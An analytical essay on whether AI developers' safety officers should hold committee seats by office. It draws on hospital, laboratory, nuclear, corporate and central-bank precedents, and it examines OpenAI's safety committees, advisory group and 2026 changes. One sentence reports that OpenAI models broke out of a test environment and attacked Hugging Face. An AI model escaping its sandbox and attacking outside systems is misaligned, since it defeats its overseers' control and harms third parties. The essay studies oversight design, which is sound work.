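These four boards are too few and too different to show how often ex officio seats keep a body working. Research on public pension boards, some of whose trustees also sit by office, covers many more cases. The contrast between the FDIC and the privacy board in early 2025 may not be due only to ex officio seats, since the president could have nominated new members to the privacy board at any point. An administration has less reason to fill seats quickly on a board that examines the administration's own conduct. A company's management might likewise be slow to fill a seat on a committee that can delay its products.

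Elections also make government an extreme case. A new president replaces the heads of many agencies within weeks, often with people from the other party chosen to reverse their predecessors' policies. An AI developer's new head of preparedness will usually disagree with the last one much less than Vought did with Chopra.

The biggest difference is how hard the seats are to abolish. Congress had to pass a law to remove the comptroller from the Federal Reserve Board, and another to give the thrift supervisor's seat on the FDIC's board to the CFPB's director. At most companies, the directors can change a committee's membership at a single meeting. A seat that exists only in a board resolution is more like the ones on the Homeland Security board, which an official could end by publishing a notice. A company could make the seat more secure by writing it into an agreement with a regulator or into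 its certificate of incorporation, which the directors of an ordinary Delaware company can't amend without shareholder approval.

At the department's other committees, this kind of protection did not save members from dismissal. In a letter released by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025), Senator Gary Peters, its senior Democrat, protested against the dismissals of 20 January and attached a list of 35 advisory committees with the legal authority for each. Congress had created 20 of them. None of those 20 was among the eight bodies that the department abolished in March, but Huffman had dismissed their members along with everyone else's. Peters asked the new secretary to reinstate or replace them. He warned that the dismissals would delay work required by law. They had already disrupted the Cyber Safety Review Board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American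 telecommunications companies.

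## Safety officers on safety committees

An American hospital that treats patients with several kinds of radioactive source must have a radiation safety committee that includes its radiation safety officer. A federal agency wrote this rule, so the hospital's managers can't abolish the seat. Similar rules cover biosafety officers at research laboratories and have covered radiation specialists at nuclear plants. AI developers have no such obligation. OpenAI came closest to this arrangement in May 2024, when it put the heads of five technical functions on a new safety committee, but they held those seats for less than four months.

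### Radiation safety officers in hospitals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for using radioactive material in medicine require the management of each licensed hospital or clinic to appoint a radiation safety officer, who must agree in writing to be responsible for the radiation protection program (section 35.24, reproduced by FindLaw). A hospital licensed for two or more of certain uses, mostly treatments rather than scans, also needs a committee. Its members must include the officer, an authorized user (usually a doctor) for each type of use, a nursing representative, and a manager who is neither the officer nor an authorized user.

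This is an ex officio seat under the successor test, because the committee must include whoever is the officer at the time. But the hospital can't appoint anyone it likes. The NRC sets training and experience requirements, the license names the officer, and a permanent replacement needs a license amendment. A regulator therefore reviews each new officer's qualifications, while nobody outside OpenAI does that for a new head of preparedness.

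A hospital may appoint a temporary officer, with the same qualifications and powers as the permanent one, for up to 60 days a year if it notifies the NRC. The hospital can appoint several temporary officers at once if no single person is qualified for all the treatments it offers. The permanent officer may also delegate tasks to associate officers, but not the authority or responsibility for the program.

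If the office stays empty for longer, treatment doesn't stop automatically, but the hospital is in breach of its license. In October 2024 the NRC issued a violation notice to Wyoming Cardiopulmonary Services because the officer named on its license had left and it had no qualified replacement until the NRC amended the license. License holders must also report within 30 days that an officer has permanently stopped serving. The NRC (2007) cited a license holder that had failed to report an officer's departure in December or the new officer's arrival in April. These rules allow a regulator to find out about a vacancy and act, though they don't guarantee that the office is always filled.

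Section 35.24 sets no quorum for the committee, but a state can add one. Under the Louisiana Administrative Code's *Radiation Safety Committee*, half the members must be present, including the officer and management's representative. If either is missing, the committee can't do business such as approving a new use of radioactive material, although treatments it had already approved could presumably continue.

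Louisiana also gives the committee some control over who joins it, because members can reject a candidate for radiation safety officer before the hospital nominates that person for its license. Changes to the safety program need the consent of both the officer and management's representative, so the other members can't outvote them. The minutes must summarize the discussion and give the vote counts, so a new officer can read what the arguments were and how closely the committee divided. A club's minutes under Robert's Rules of Order would leave this out.

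Much of the officer's power doesn't depend on the committee. Section 35.24 requires the hospital to give the officer enough authority, time and resources to "stop unsafe operations", and the officer keeps that authority even after losing a committee vote.

The NRC may soon loosen some of these rules. It published its proposal, *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing* (2026), in July and took comments until 10 September. The proposal would let a temporary officer serve for 120 days a year, and would drop the nursing seat but keep the officer's. A seat fixed by regulation can evidently be removed too, but only after the regulator publishes its plan and hears objections.

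### Biosafety officers in laboratories

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, requires institutions that do certain genetic research to have a biosafety committee. The committee must include a biosafety officer if the work is dangerous enough. According to the University of Miami's *2014 IBC self assessment*, a checklist based on the NIH guidelines, this applies to work at the two highest containment levels and to work with vessels of more than 10 liters. The institution should identify the officer on the roster it files with NIH.

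NIH plans to replace those guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the rules to biohazards in general and keep the officer's seat at the two highest levels. It would also require the seat for research on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. The officer would have to be a voting member. The committee would need at least five members, two of them with no other connection to the institution.

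The draft requires institutions to appoint "a" biosafety officer to the committee, so a university with two could choose between them, while a university with only one would have to appoint that person. In either case, the officer's successor would be next in line for the seat.

The draft's membership rules let an outside consultant stand in for the required expert on ecological risk but make no such allowance for the biosafety officer. If the officer left, a high-containment laboratory would no longer have a properly constituted committee. The membership rules don't require the laboratory to halt experiments immediately, but NIH could add conditions to the institution's funding or end it. Because the rules cover everything the institution does, a breach in a privately funded laboratory could put the institution's NIH grants at risk.

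Outsiders would also have a good chance of noticing the gap. NIH wants institutions to post a continuously updated list of committee members where possible, and they would have to publish approved minutes. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't commit the company to publishing a list of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) members.

Linking the seat to the level of danger would suit AI companies. Their frameworks already sort models by capability, so a rule could require a safety officer on the committee once a developer had a model above a certain level. A small company with an ordinary chatbot would not need one.

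### Review committees at nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's technical specifications are part of its operating license, and older specifications list the members of the plant's review committee by job. An old set for Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, held by the NRC, lists eleven positions. The station superintendent chairs the committee, and the other members are the assistant superintendent, seven engineers with different specialties, a shift superintendent and the health physicist, who is responsible for radiation protection.

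The chair can appoint alternates in writing, but only temporarily, and no more than two may take part at once. Without that limit, busy managers could send their deputies every time. Another plant's rules in the NRC's files have the same limit, and also require one member to meet the agency's standard for a radiation protection manager. That requirement keeps the expertise on the committee whatever the member's job title, so it would survive a reorganization better than a list of positions.

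The quorum rules did less to ensure that the radiation specialist was present. At the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, the specifications held by the NRC (1987) set the quorum at the chairman or vice chairman and five other members, including alternates, so the committee could meet without its radiation specialist. The Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute, which ran a research reactor, asked the NRC to change its specifications to a stricter rule, under which a quorum would require both the facility director and the radiation protection officer.

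Duane Arnold's committee reviewed operating procedures, tests and modifications that could affect nuclear safety. Without a quorum, it could not have reviewed proposed changes, so they would have had to wait while the reactor kept running as before. That default is fairly safe for a plant whose existing operations a regulator has already examined. At OpenAI, by contrast, releases go ahead by default, so a missing quorum would not delay them.

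Peach Bottom's committee also had an obvious weakness. Its function was to advise the station superintendent, who also chaired it, and the other ten members were on his staff. All eleven seats would pass smoothly from one holder to the next, but those ten members would still be advising their boss.

In *Relocation of Technical Specification Administrative Controls Related to Quality Assurance* (1995), the NRC noted that plant owners kept asking for license amendments because reorganizations had made details such as the lists of positions out of date. The agency allowed owners to move the rules on review committees into the plant's quality assurance plan. Owners could then make many changes themselves, but still needed the NRC's advance approval for any that reduced their commitments.

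AI developers reorganize more often than power stations do, so the same compromise might work for them. A developer could freely rename an office or split its duties, but it would need outside consent to reduce safety staff's seats or powers.

### OpenAI's committee of May 2024

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations. It had nine members: three outside directors, the chief executive, and five employees who led technical functions. Paul Nakasone became the tenth member in June, when he joined the board.

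By mid-September, only two of the nine original members of OpenAI's safety committee remained. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, reported that Zico Kolter would chair a new version of the committee, with Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Nakasone as members.

| Member | Office in May 2024 | Mid-September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | Outside director | On the committee |
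| Nicole Seligman | Outside director | On the committee |
| Bret Taylor | Outside director and chair | Off the committee, same office |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Off the committee, same office |
| Aleksander Madry | Head of preparedness | Moved to other work in July |
| John Schulman | Head of alignment science | Left for Anthropic in August |
| Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems | Promoted in August |
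| Matt Knight | Head of security | Off the committee, same office |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist | Off the committee, same office |

Staff turnover explains only a small part of the change in the safety committee's membership. Of the nine members in May, only Schulman had left OpenAI. Madry and Weng had changed jobs within the company, and Weng's new post, vice president of research and safety, still covered the same field. The other four who came off the committee held the same offices as in May. Altman, Knight and Pachocki lost their places because OpenAI rebuilt the committee without any employees. It also left out Taylor, an outside director.

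OpenAI did not say in its May announcement that successors would inherit the five seats. It updated the announcement in June to add Nakasone, but listed no new member there after Madry changed jobs in July or Schulman left in August. If the head of preparedness had held a seat ex officio, Madry's successor should have joined the committee. OpenAI might have filled the seat without announcing it, so this is only weak evidence that the appointments were personal.

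Ex officio seats would have helped for a few weeks at most. Madry's and Schulman's successors might have joined the committee over the summer, but they would have lost their seats in September along with the other staff members.

There were good reasons for the redesign. Independent oversight was one of the 90-day review's recommendations. The old committee could only advise the board, whereas the new one could supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch, as Morris reported. None of the five officers was a director, so under Delaware's default rule they could hardly have kept full seats once the committee had the power to delay a launch.

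Insiders also held six of the old committee's nine seats. They were Altman and five OpenAI employees who ultimately reported to him. Making those six seats ex officio would have made the insider majority permanent. To address this kind of conflict, NIH's draft bars committee members from reviewing their own projects, except to supply information. Under such a rule, Pachocki would have had to stand aside from most of the committee's reviews, because most would have covered models his researchers had built.

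The drawback of the September arrangement is that the people who know most about the tests no longer sit with the people who decide. Company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the directors may hear a more polished account than the head of preparedness would give them. Making the chief safety officer a standing observer would be a sensible compromise, since the officer would attend the committee's meetings without giving management a vote.

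### The same offices in 2026

A committee with seats for OpenAI's main safety posts would have changed members often. The safety systems job passed from Weng, who left the company in November 2024, to Johannes Heidecke and then, in July 2026, to Saachi Jain as interim head. OpenAI filled the long-vacant preparedness job in February 2026 by hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

The Frontier Governance Framework lets the holders of both offices propose changes to it, but OpenAI's legal staff decide which updates it needs. Material changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the European Union.

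This gives the safety officers much less than a seat would. Suppose the head of preparedness proposed making one of the framework's risk thresholds stricter. The legal staff could reject the change, and the framework wouldn't require them to tell the committee about the proposal. With a seat, the head of preparedness could raise it with the committee directly. Sending rejected safety proposals to the committee would make up much of the difference and take the company little effort.

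### Whether the preparedness team still exists

In August 2026 it became unclear whether OpenAI still had a preparedness team to lead. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team, which assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), summarizing the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, wrote that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that nobody seemed to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. Dent (2026) covered the same report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness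 team as part of a 'streamlining' process*.

The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web had published Constantin's article without first asking the company for comment. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain as "our head of safety". The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added the denial.

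The two accounts agree, as Constantin notes, that the work is divided by subject. They disagree about whether the people doing it still make up a team. Constantin worried in the article that no single team now saw all of the work, and OpenAI's answer seems to be that Jain does. That is reasonable if she has the time and staff to bring the work together. But the denial, as quoted, doesn't mention a head of preparedness, and it gives Jain a title that isn't in the Frontier Governance Framework.

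Either account would create a problem for a committee seat reserved for the head of preparedness. If the Financial Times is right, that position may have lost its team or may no longer exist. If OpenAI is right, the team survives, but someone would still have to decide whether the seat belonged to its head, one of the subject leaders or Jain. A hospital would have had to settle such a question by now, because it must tell the NRC who its radiation safety officer is. OpenAI publicly named the executive in charge of this work only after a reporter's article prompted it to.

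### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to maintain a responsible scaling officer. The officer approves training and deployment decisions that fall under the policy, handles reports of violations by the company, and must promptly tell the board about breaches that pose a material risk of catastrophe. For a model that needs stronger safeguards, the chief executive and the officer decide together whether to go ahead. Before the release, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that selects some of the directors.

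These powers belong to the office and pass to each new holder. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post for its first year, and Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, took over in October 2024. The handover needed no vote on a committee seat, because the policy doesn't give the officer a seat. A radiation safety officer's power to stop unsafe work is likewise separate from the officer's committee seat. But Anthropic's policy sets no required qualifications for the post and no limit on how long it may stay empty, and no regulator approves the choice. Kaplan was also Anthropic's chief science officer, so he helped lead the research that produced the models he was checking.

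Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities go to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as two internal councils and a compliance council at Google. In 2025 the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, led the Responsibility and Safety Council jointly with Helen King, who ran the company's responsibility work. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council. The framework doesn't list the councils' members by office, so it doesn't show whether Ibrahim's successor would inherit her place. Legg's role seems more tied to him personally, since few people could replace a founder who has worked on the subject for decades.

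Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff assess a model's dangerous capabilities before and after adding safeguards, then make a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance. Staff must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to a low or medium level and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives or their delegates make the final decision to approve or reject the recommendation. This power comes with the office, so it passes to successors, but the executives' other duties may include selling the product. The framework doesn't reserve a vote for a separate safety officer.

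Of the three arrangements, Anthropic's gives a safety officer the clearest power and also relies most on one person. A Google DeepMind council can continue its work when a member leaves, but Anthropic would need a new or acting responsible scaling officer before it could follow its own release procedure.

### What the law requires of AI developers

California and the European Union both expect AI developers to organize responsibility for safety, but neither requires them to put a safety officer on a committee. The European rules are much more specific about who should be responsible.

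California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. Developers choose these practices and may assign responsibility to a committee, a chief risk officer or the legal department, but the act doesn't require them to name anyone.

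The act bars developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to their managers. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter. A safety officer without a seat therefore has a protected way to reach the board. This is useful in a crisis, but reporting wrongdoing is a poor substitute for taking part in ordinary decisions about whether the tests were good enough.

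OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, signatories should assign four kinds of responsibility: overseeing the company's handling of systemic risk, managing the risks directly, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it has been effective. The board or another independent body can do the overseeing.

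The code also describes an arrangement that will normally be enough, though a company can meet the code's aims in another way. A board committee or an independent council oversees the risks, and at least one member of senior management, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work. That person must not also be responsible for research or product development. This comes close to requiring an independent safety officer at the top of the company, although it doesn't put that officer on the oversight committee.

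The condition about research would disqualify someone with Kaplan's two jobs at Anthropic, so the company would have to give the monitoring role to another executive or justify a different structure. At OpenAI, which moved its safety work into its research organization in July 2026, Jain could qualify if she belongs to senior management and doesn't run research herself. But the code's wording concerns the officer's own duties, so it doesn't clearly rule out a safety officer who reports to the head of research. Such an officer might find it hard to delay that person's model.

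OpenAI's framework mostly assigns these duties to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California act, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Because the responsibility belongs to a company, it doesn't fall vacant when someone resigns. The document itself doesn't give the name or title of the person who must act when a test result looks bad, but refers to the Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive or a designee decides.

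California's law could still give some legal force to a committee seat that a company chose to create. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. If OpenAI's framework said that the head of safety attends every meeting of the Safety and Security Committee, excluding the head of safety from a meeting could break the law. OpenAI could later remove the commitment, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

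## Chief executives: their own seats and their power over other offices

Safety officers at AI developers answer to the chief executive, who usually also sits on the board. That seat rarely comes with the office, and OpenAI once went fifteen weeks with a chief executive who wasn't a director. The chief executive's power to fill other offices matters more for safety oversight than the board seat does. If a company reserves a committee seat for its head of preparedness, a chief executive who picks the head of preparedness in effect picks the committee member too.

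### Custom, contract and bylaw

Most large American companies put their chief executive on the board. In listed companies, the chief executive usually holds this seat by custom. The board nominates the chief executive each year, and the shareholders nearly always approve.

An employment agreement can strengthen the link between the chief executive's job and a board seat by committing the company to nominate him or her for as long as the job lasts. It can also let the chief executive leave with severance pay if the board breaks that promise. The agreement doesn't bind the shareholders, and it covers one named person, so the next chief executive has to negotiate a new one.

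The main shareholders of startups backed by venture capital often sign a voting agreement that reserves one board seat for whoever is chief executive. They promise to vote the new chief executive into that seat when the job changes hands. These agreements normally end when the company goes public.

Nonprofits can write a board seat for their executive director into their bylaws, and many do. OpenAI's parent is a nonprofit, so it could have had such a clause in 2023.

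### OpenAI from November 2023 to March 2024

When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, he also lost his seat on the board. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company could have dismissed him only as chief executive, but a nonprofit without shareholders can give its directors the power to remove one another.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, replaced her within days. Neither joined the board. When Altman agreed to return, the new initial board consisted of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Altman rejoined it on 8 March 2024, along with three new directors, after an outside law firm had finished reviewing his dismissal.

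If the bylaws had attached a seat to the office, Murati, Shear and Altman should each have become directors on taking the job. Altman needed a separate decision in March, so his directorship fails the successor test. His earlier history is also consistent with a personal seat, since he had been on the board since 2015 and became chief executive only in 2019. The bylaws may have provided a seat that the settlement suspended, but the board would then have had to amend them during a crisis, so a personal seat is the simpler explanation.

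An ex officio seat for the chief executive would have made the settlement harder to reach, because it would have put Altman on the board that was reviewing his conduct. The new directors wanted him to run the company while outside lawyers examined how he had behaved towards the old board. Because the two posts were separate, they could make him chief executive at once and hold back the directorship until they had the lawyers' findings.

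Altman's fifteen weeks as chief executive without a board seat also suggest that a chief executive loses fairly little by not having one. He could still hire, reorganize and launch products. He couldn't vote on his own pay or dismissal, or on who joined the board, but a careful board would exclude its chief executive from those votes anyway.

### Whether a chief executive belongs on a safety committee

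OpenAI put its chief executive, Sam Altman, on the safety committee it formed in May 2024, but left him off when it rebuilt the committee that September.

The main arguments for including the chief executive are information and authority. The chief executive knows the launch schedule, what competitors are about to release and how much computing power the safety teams have asked for. A committee of outside directors may have to request each of these facts, and it can't request what it doesn't know about. The chief executive can also act on a concern immediately. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Management can order such a pause in an afternoon, without waiting for a committee to meet. Including the chief executive also means they can't later claim to have been unaware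 of a warning given at a meeting they attended.

The main argument against giving the chief executive a seat is that he or she would be reviewing his or her own decisions. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee approves each release, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviews that approval. A chief executive on the SSC would therefore be reviewing his or her own approval or a designee's. Standing aside from those votes would solve the formal problem but leave the chief executive little to vote on. Safety staff would also have to present bad results in front of the person who sets their pay and wants the launch.

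Company audit committees have dealt with the same conflict for decades. Only independent directors may sit on the audit committee of a company listed on the main American exchanges. The chief executive and finance chief often attend part of the meeting to answer questions, then leave so that the auditors can speak freely. A safety committee that did the same would get nearly all the chief executive's information without giving him or her a vote, and the chief executive could use the authority to act just as well from outside the committee.

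An internal advisory group has even less reason to include the chief executive, who receives its advice anyway. Members may also soften that advice if the chief executive helps to write it.

### Who fills OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the chief executive or a designee ("OpenAI Leadership") appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for one-year terms and makes the final decision on each release. Leadership also picks the SAG chair, a role that is expected to rotate. SAG has no ability to "filibuster", so it can't stop a release by delaying its advice.

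SAG decides some matters itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also settles disagreements about whether the framework covers a particular model, which could be important because a model outside the framework's scope needs no SAG review. But the chair makes any final decision the group needs, and the chief executive chooses the chair.

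The framework does not limit who the designee can be. A chief executive could delegate the release decision to the head of research, whose department built the model, or to an executive with sales targets. The designee could also appoint the members of SAG, since the framework gives both powers to "Leadership" without separating them.

SAG also reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes recommendations, and leadership decides. Within management, the chief executive therefore has the final say over rules that constrain their own decisions.

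The board sits above management, and its power to reverse a decision is strong if the directors use it in time. They could withdraw a model that runs on OpenAI's own computers, but could not recall one after the company had let people download its weights, the numbers that make it work.

### What changed in 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that most of the existing document dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI thought it no longer fitted the systems it was building. The announcement does not mention SAG or who appoints its members.

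The old framework stayed in use in the meantime. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the framework's thresholds to the Astra model and classed Astra as the company's first model with critical cyber capabilities. The appointment rules of April 2025 therefore appear to have remained in force after the August announcement.

OpenAI's next step could do more to limit the chief executive. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, recommends that developers produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The paper also recommends that several senior leaders review the document and that each be able to veto the run. The reviewers include the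 head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second Chinese report, by 卜, describes two further checks. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the people running the training have to respond. Oversight bodies such as the SSC can also see the safety case. In September, OpenAI was already putting the guidelines into practice and working on a framework to codify them.

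These vetoes belong to offices, so a new head of safety would inherit one. They also give an officer more power over training than any member of SAG has over a release. The protection they provide depends on who can dismiss the officer. If a head of safety vetoes a run and is dismissed a month later, the veto has delayed the run by only a month. The research leader's veto probably protects the least, because it applies to runs that the research leader's own department wants. OpenAI tries to correct for this by holding the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews, but senior management conducts those reviews.

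A veto is weaker than a required approval when an office is vacant. A run that needs the head of safety's signature cannot proceed while the office is vacant, but one that the head of safety may only veto can go ahead because nobody is there to object. A company that writes these vetoes into a formal framework should therefore state either that an acting holder has the veto or that the run must wait until the office is filled.

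OpenAI may also be able to change the appointment rules without disclosing the change. It has to disclose material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, but the SAG rules are in an appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which the Frontier Governance Framework cites for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. The company could argue that changing the appendix doesn't change the Frontier Governance Framework. Copying the appointment rules into the Frontier Governance Framework itself would close this gap.

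### When the chief executive changes

A new chief executive has ordinary reasons to replace senior staff. They may want people whose judgement they already know, or may have promised the board a reorganization. Some officers leave on their own because they were loyal to the predecessor or had wanted the top job. A safety officer is at least as likely to be replaced or to leave as a head of sales, since the new chief executive may have been hired to speed up the company's releases.

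If the safety officer also has an ex officio seat on a committee, a new chief executive who appoints a new officer also changes the committee's membership, and no director votes on either change. A personally appointed director would have stayed through the same handover. An ex officio seat continues when its holder leaves, but a new chief executive can change who fills it.

SAG's one-year terms would have a similar effect without any dismissals, because a new chief executive could leave members off the next list. If the terms end at dates spread evenly over the year, half expire within six months of the chief executive's arrival and all within twelve. If they all end on the same date, the chief executive could replace the entire group in one day.

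Banks have a partial remedy. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, advises that a bank's board or risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer, and that the bank should publicly disclose a dismissal. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for its head of safety. But a chief executive may ignore an officer whom the board has imposed and rely instead on a trusted deputy with no formal role. Requiring the board's consent only for dismissal would avoid most of that problem, since the chief executive would still choose the officer.

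### A measure from central banks

Economists have studied a closely related problem in central banks, where a new government may find a way to install its own governor even if the law gives the governor a long term and full independence. To measure what happens in practice, *Political Influence on the Central Bank* (Cukierman and Webb, 1995) used the share of political transitions followed within six months by a new governor. A high share suggests that the governor's job depends on the government's goodwill.

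The six-month count is more informative than the overall turnover rate because it takes timing into account. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007) examined governors in 137 countries between 1970 and 2004. Governors were more likely to lose their posts in years with elections or political instability, which fits the idea behind the six-month count. But they were also more likely to go when inflation was high, and when they had already served much of their term. Frequent turnover may therefore mean that governors were failing at the job rather than that politicians were interfering. The study concludes that the overall turnover rate is a poor indicator of independence.

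More recent research examines why each governor left. In *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) collected 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. They first set aside changes that followed normal procedures and in which the press had reported neither displeasure with the old governor nor political favor towards the new one. All three then independently read the news coverage of the remaining cases. They excluded departures over personal scandals and classed the rest as politically motivated.

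Most advanced economies in the sample had no politically motivated changes of governor, while in four emerging economies they made up at least three quarters of all changes. Inflation was higher and more volatile under governors appointed through these changes. After a political change, expectations of long-term inflation rose by one percentage point more over two years than in a comparison group if the new governor held unorthodox views, but didn't change if the new governor was orthodox.

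One of their cases closely resembles the non-renewal of a SAG member. For two decades, every governor of India's central bank had received a two-year extension after an initial three-year term. In 2016 Raghuram Rajan came under public attack and left when his three-year term ended. Nobody dismissed him, so a count of early removals would have missed the case. Bolhuis and colleagues classed it as politically motivated because of the attacks in the preceding weeks.

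### Making the same count at AI developers

To apply the six-month measure to AI developers, a researcher would first choose which safety posts to track at each company. They would have to do this before looking at the results, because they might otherwise be tempted to include the posts that changed. They would then list every change of chief executive and record whether each post had a new holder, or had disappeared, within six months.

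OpenAI's 2023 crisis is the only usable episode among the four companies. Founders still run Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Satya Nadella became Microsoft's chief executive in 2014, years before the company had comparable safety posts. The table covers the six months from Altman's return on 22 November 2023 to 22 May 2024.

| Post at OpenAI | Holder in November 2023 | Next change | Within six months |
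|---|---|---|---|
| Chief scientist | Ilya Sutskever | Left in May 2024 | Yes |
| Co-lead of long-term alignment research | Jan Leike | Left in May 2024 | Yes |
| Head of preparedness | Aleksander Madry | Moved in July 2024 | No |
| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng | Promoted in August 2024 | No |
| Head of security | Matt Knight | Same post in September 2024 | No |

The result is two out of five, or 40%, but it depends heavily on the length of the window. Sutskever and Leike both left about a week before the cutoff. The share would be zero with a five-month window and 80% with a ten-month one.

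It's also unclear whether Altman's return was a transition in the relevant sense, because he had largely chosen the company's senior staff and so had less reason than a newcomer to replace them. Sutskever was a special case because he was one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. Leike resigned and said publicly that the company was putting products ahead of safety. Neither departure looks like the result of a new chief executive bringing in a new team, though both had a lot to do with who was in charge.

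High turnover in ordinary times makes the figure even harder to interpret. Besides Johannes Heidecke, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists three other recent departures: Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year; Joshua Achiam, who had led work on mission alignment; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Altman was chief executive throughout. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused some of its training that August. Safety staff evidently leave over what the company does as well as who runs it.

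A rough calculation shows how much turnover to expect by chance. If a post changes hands at a constant rate and holders last T years on average, the probability of at least one change in w years is 1 − e^(−w/T). The chance of a change in any six months is therefore about 10% for a central bank governor who serves five years on average, and about 28% for a safety post with an average tenure of 18 months. A 40% turnover rate in the six months after political transitions would be striking at a central bank but only modestly above the normal rate for the safety post at an AI developer.

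Distinguishing a true rate of 50% from a background rate of 28% would take about 36 changes of chief executive, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four companies whose chief executives each lasted six years would take 54 years to produce that many. Following five posts at each company would provide less than five times as much evidence, because one reorganization can change several posts together. Adding more companies would help, but many smaller developers have no separate safety post to count.

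## Committee chairs whose office carries a place on another board

A chief executive can usually replace the head of safety, but has much less say over who chairs a committee of the board. If the chair's office also carries a place on a second board, the chair can see what both bodies are doing. The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), for example, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and may attend OpenAI Group's board meetings.

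Banks link their board committees for similar reasons. Under Germany's Banking Act, at least one member of each committee of a bank's supervisory board should also sit on another committee, so that the committees cooperate and share expertise. Some large banks do this by putting the chair of the risk committee on the committee that sets executives' pay. Pay can reward the risks that a risk committee is trying to limit. For example, if lenders earn bonuses on this year's new loans, they have little reason to worry about defaults five years from now. A risk chair who sits on the pay committee can object to such a bonus plan before the committee approves it.

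At a bank, both committees belong to the same board, and the risk chair normally votes on each. OpenAI's arrangement involves the boards of two corporations, and the chair can vote on only one of them.

### The chair's rights at OpenAI Group

This arrangement is one of the commitments that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured in October 2025. Under paragraph 10 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the chair must be a director of the Foundation but not of the Group. The chair may attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees, and receives everything the board regularly gets, plus anything else it receives about AI safety and security.

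Paragraph 10 names Zico Kolter only once, as the person who would be chair when the restructuring closed. The observation rights belong to "the Chair of the SSC", so they pass to the next chair without a further decision. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice's summary of that state's terms, lists Kolter as chair "initially" and gives him the observation rights "as chair".

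The place at the Group's board is ex officio under the successor test, although it is an observer's place and not a full seat. The chair's seat on the Foundation's board is different because a person needs it before becoming chair and could keep it after giving up the chair.

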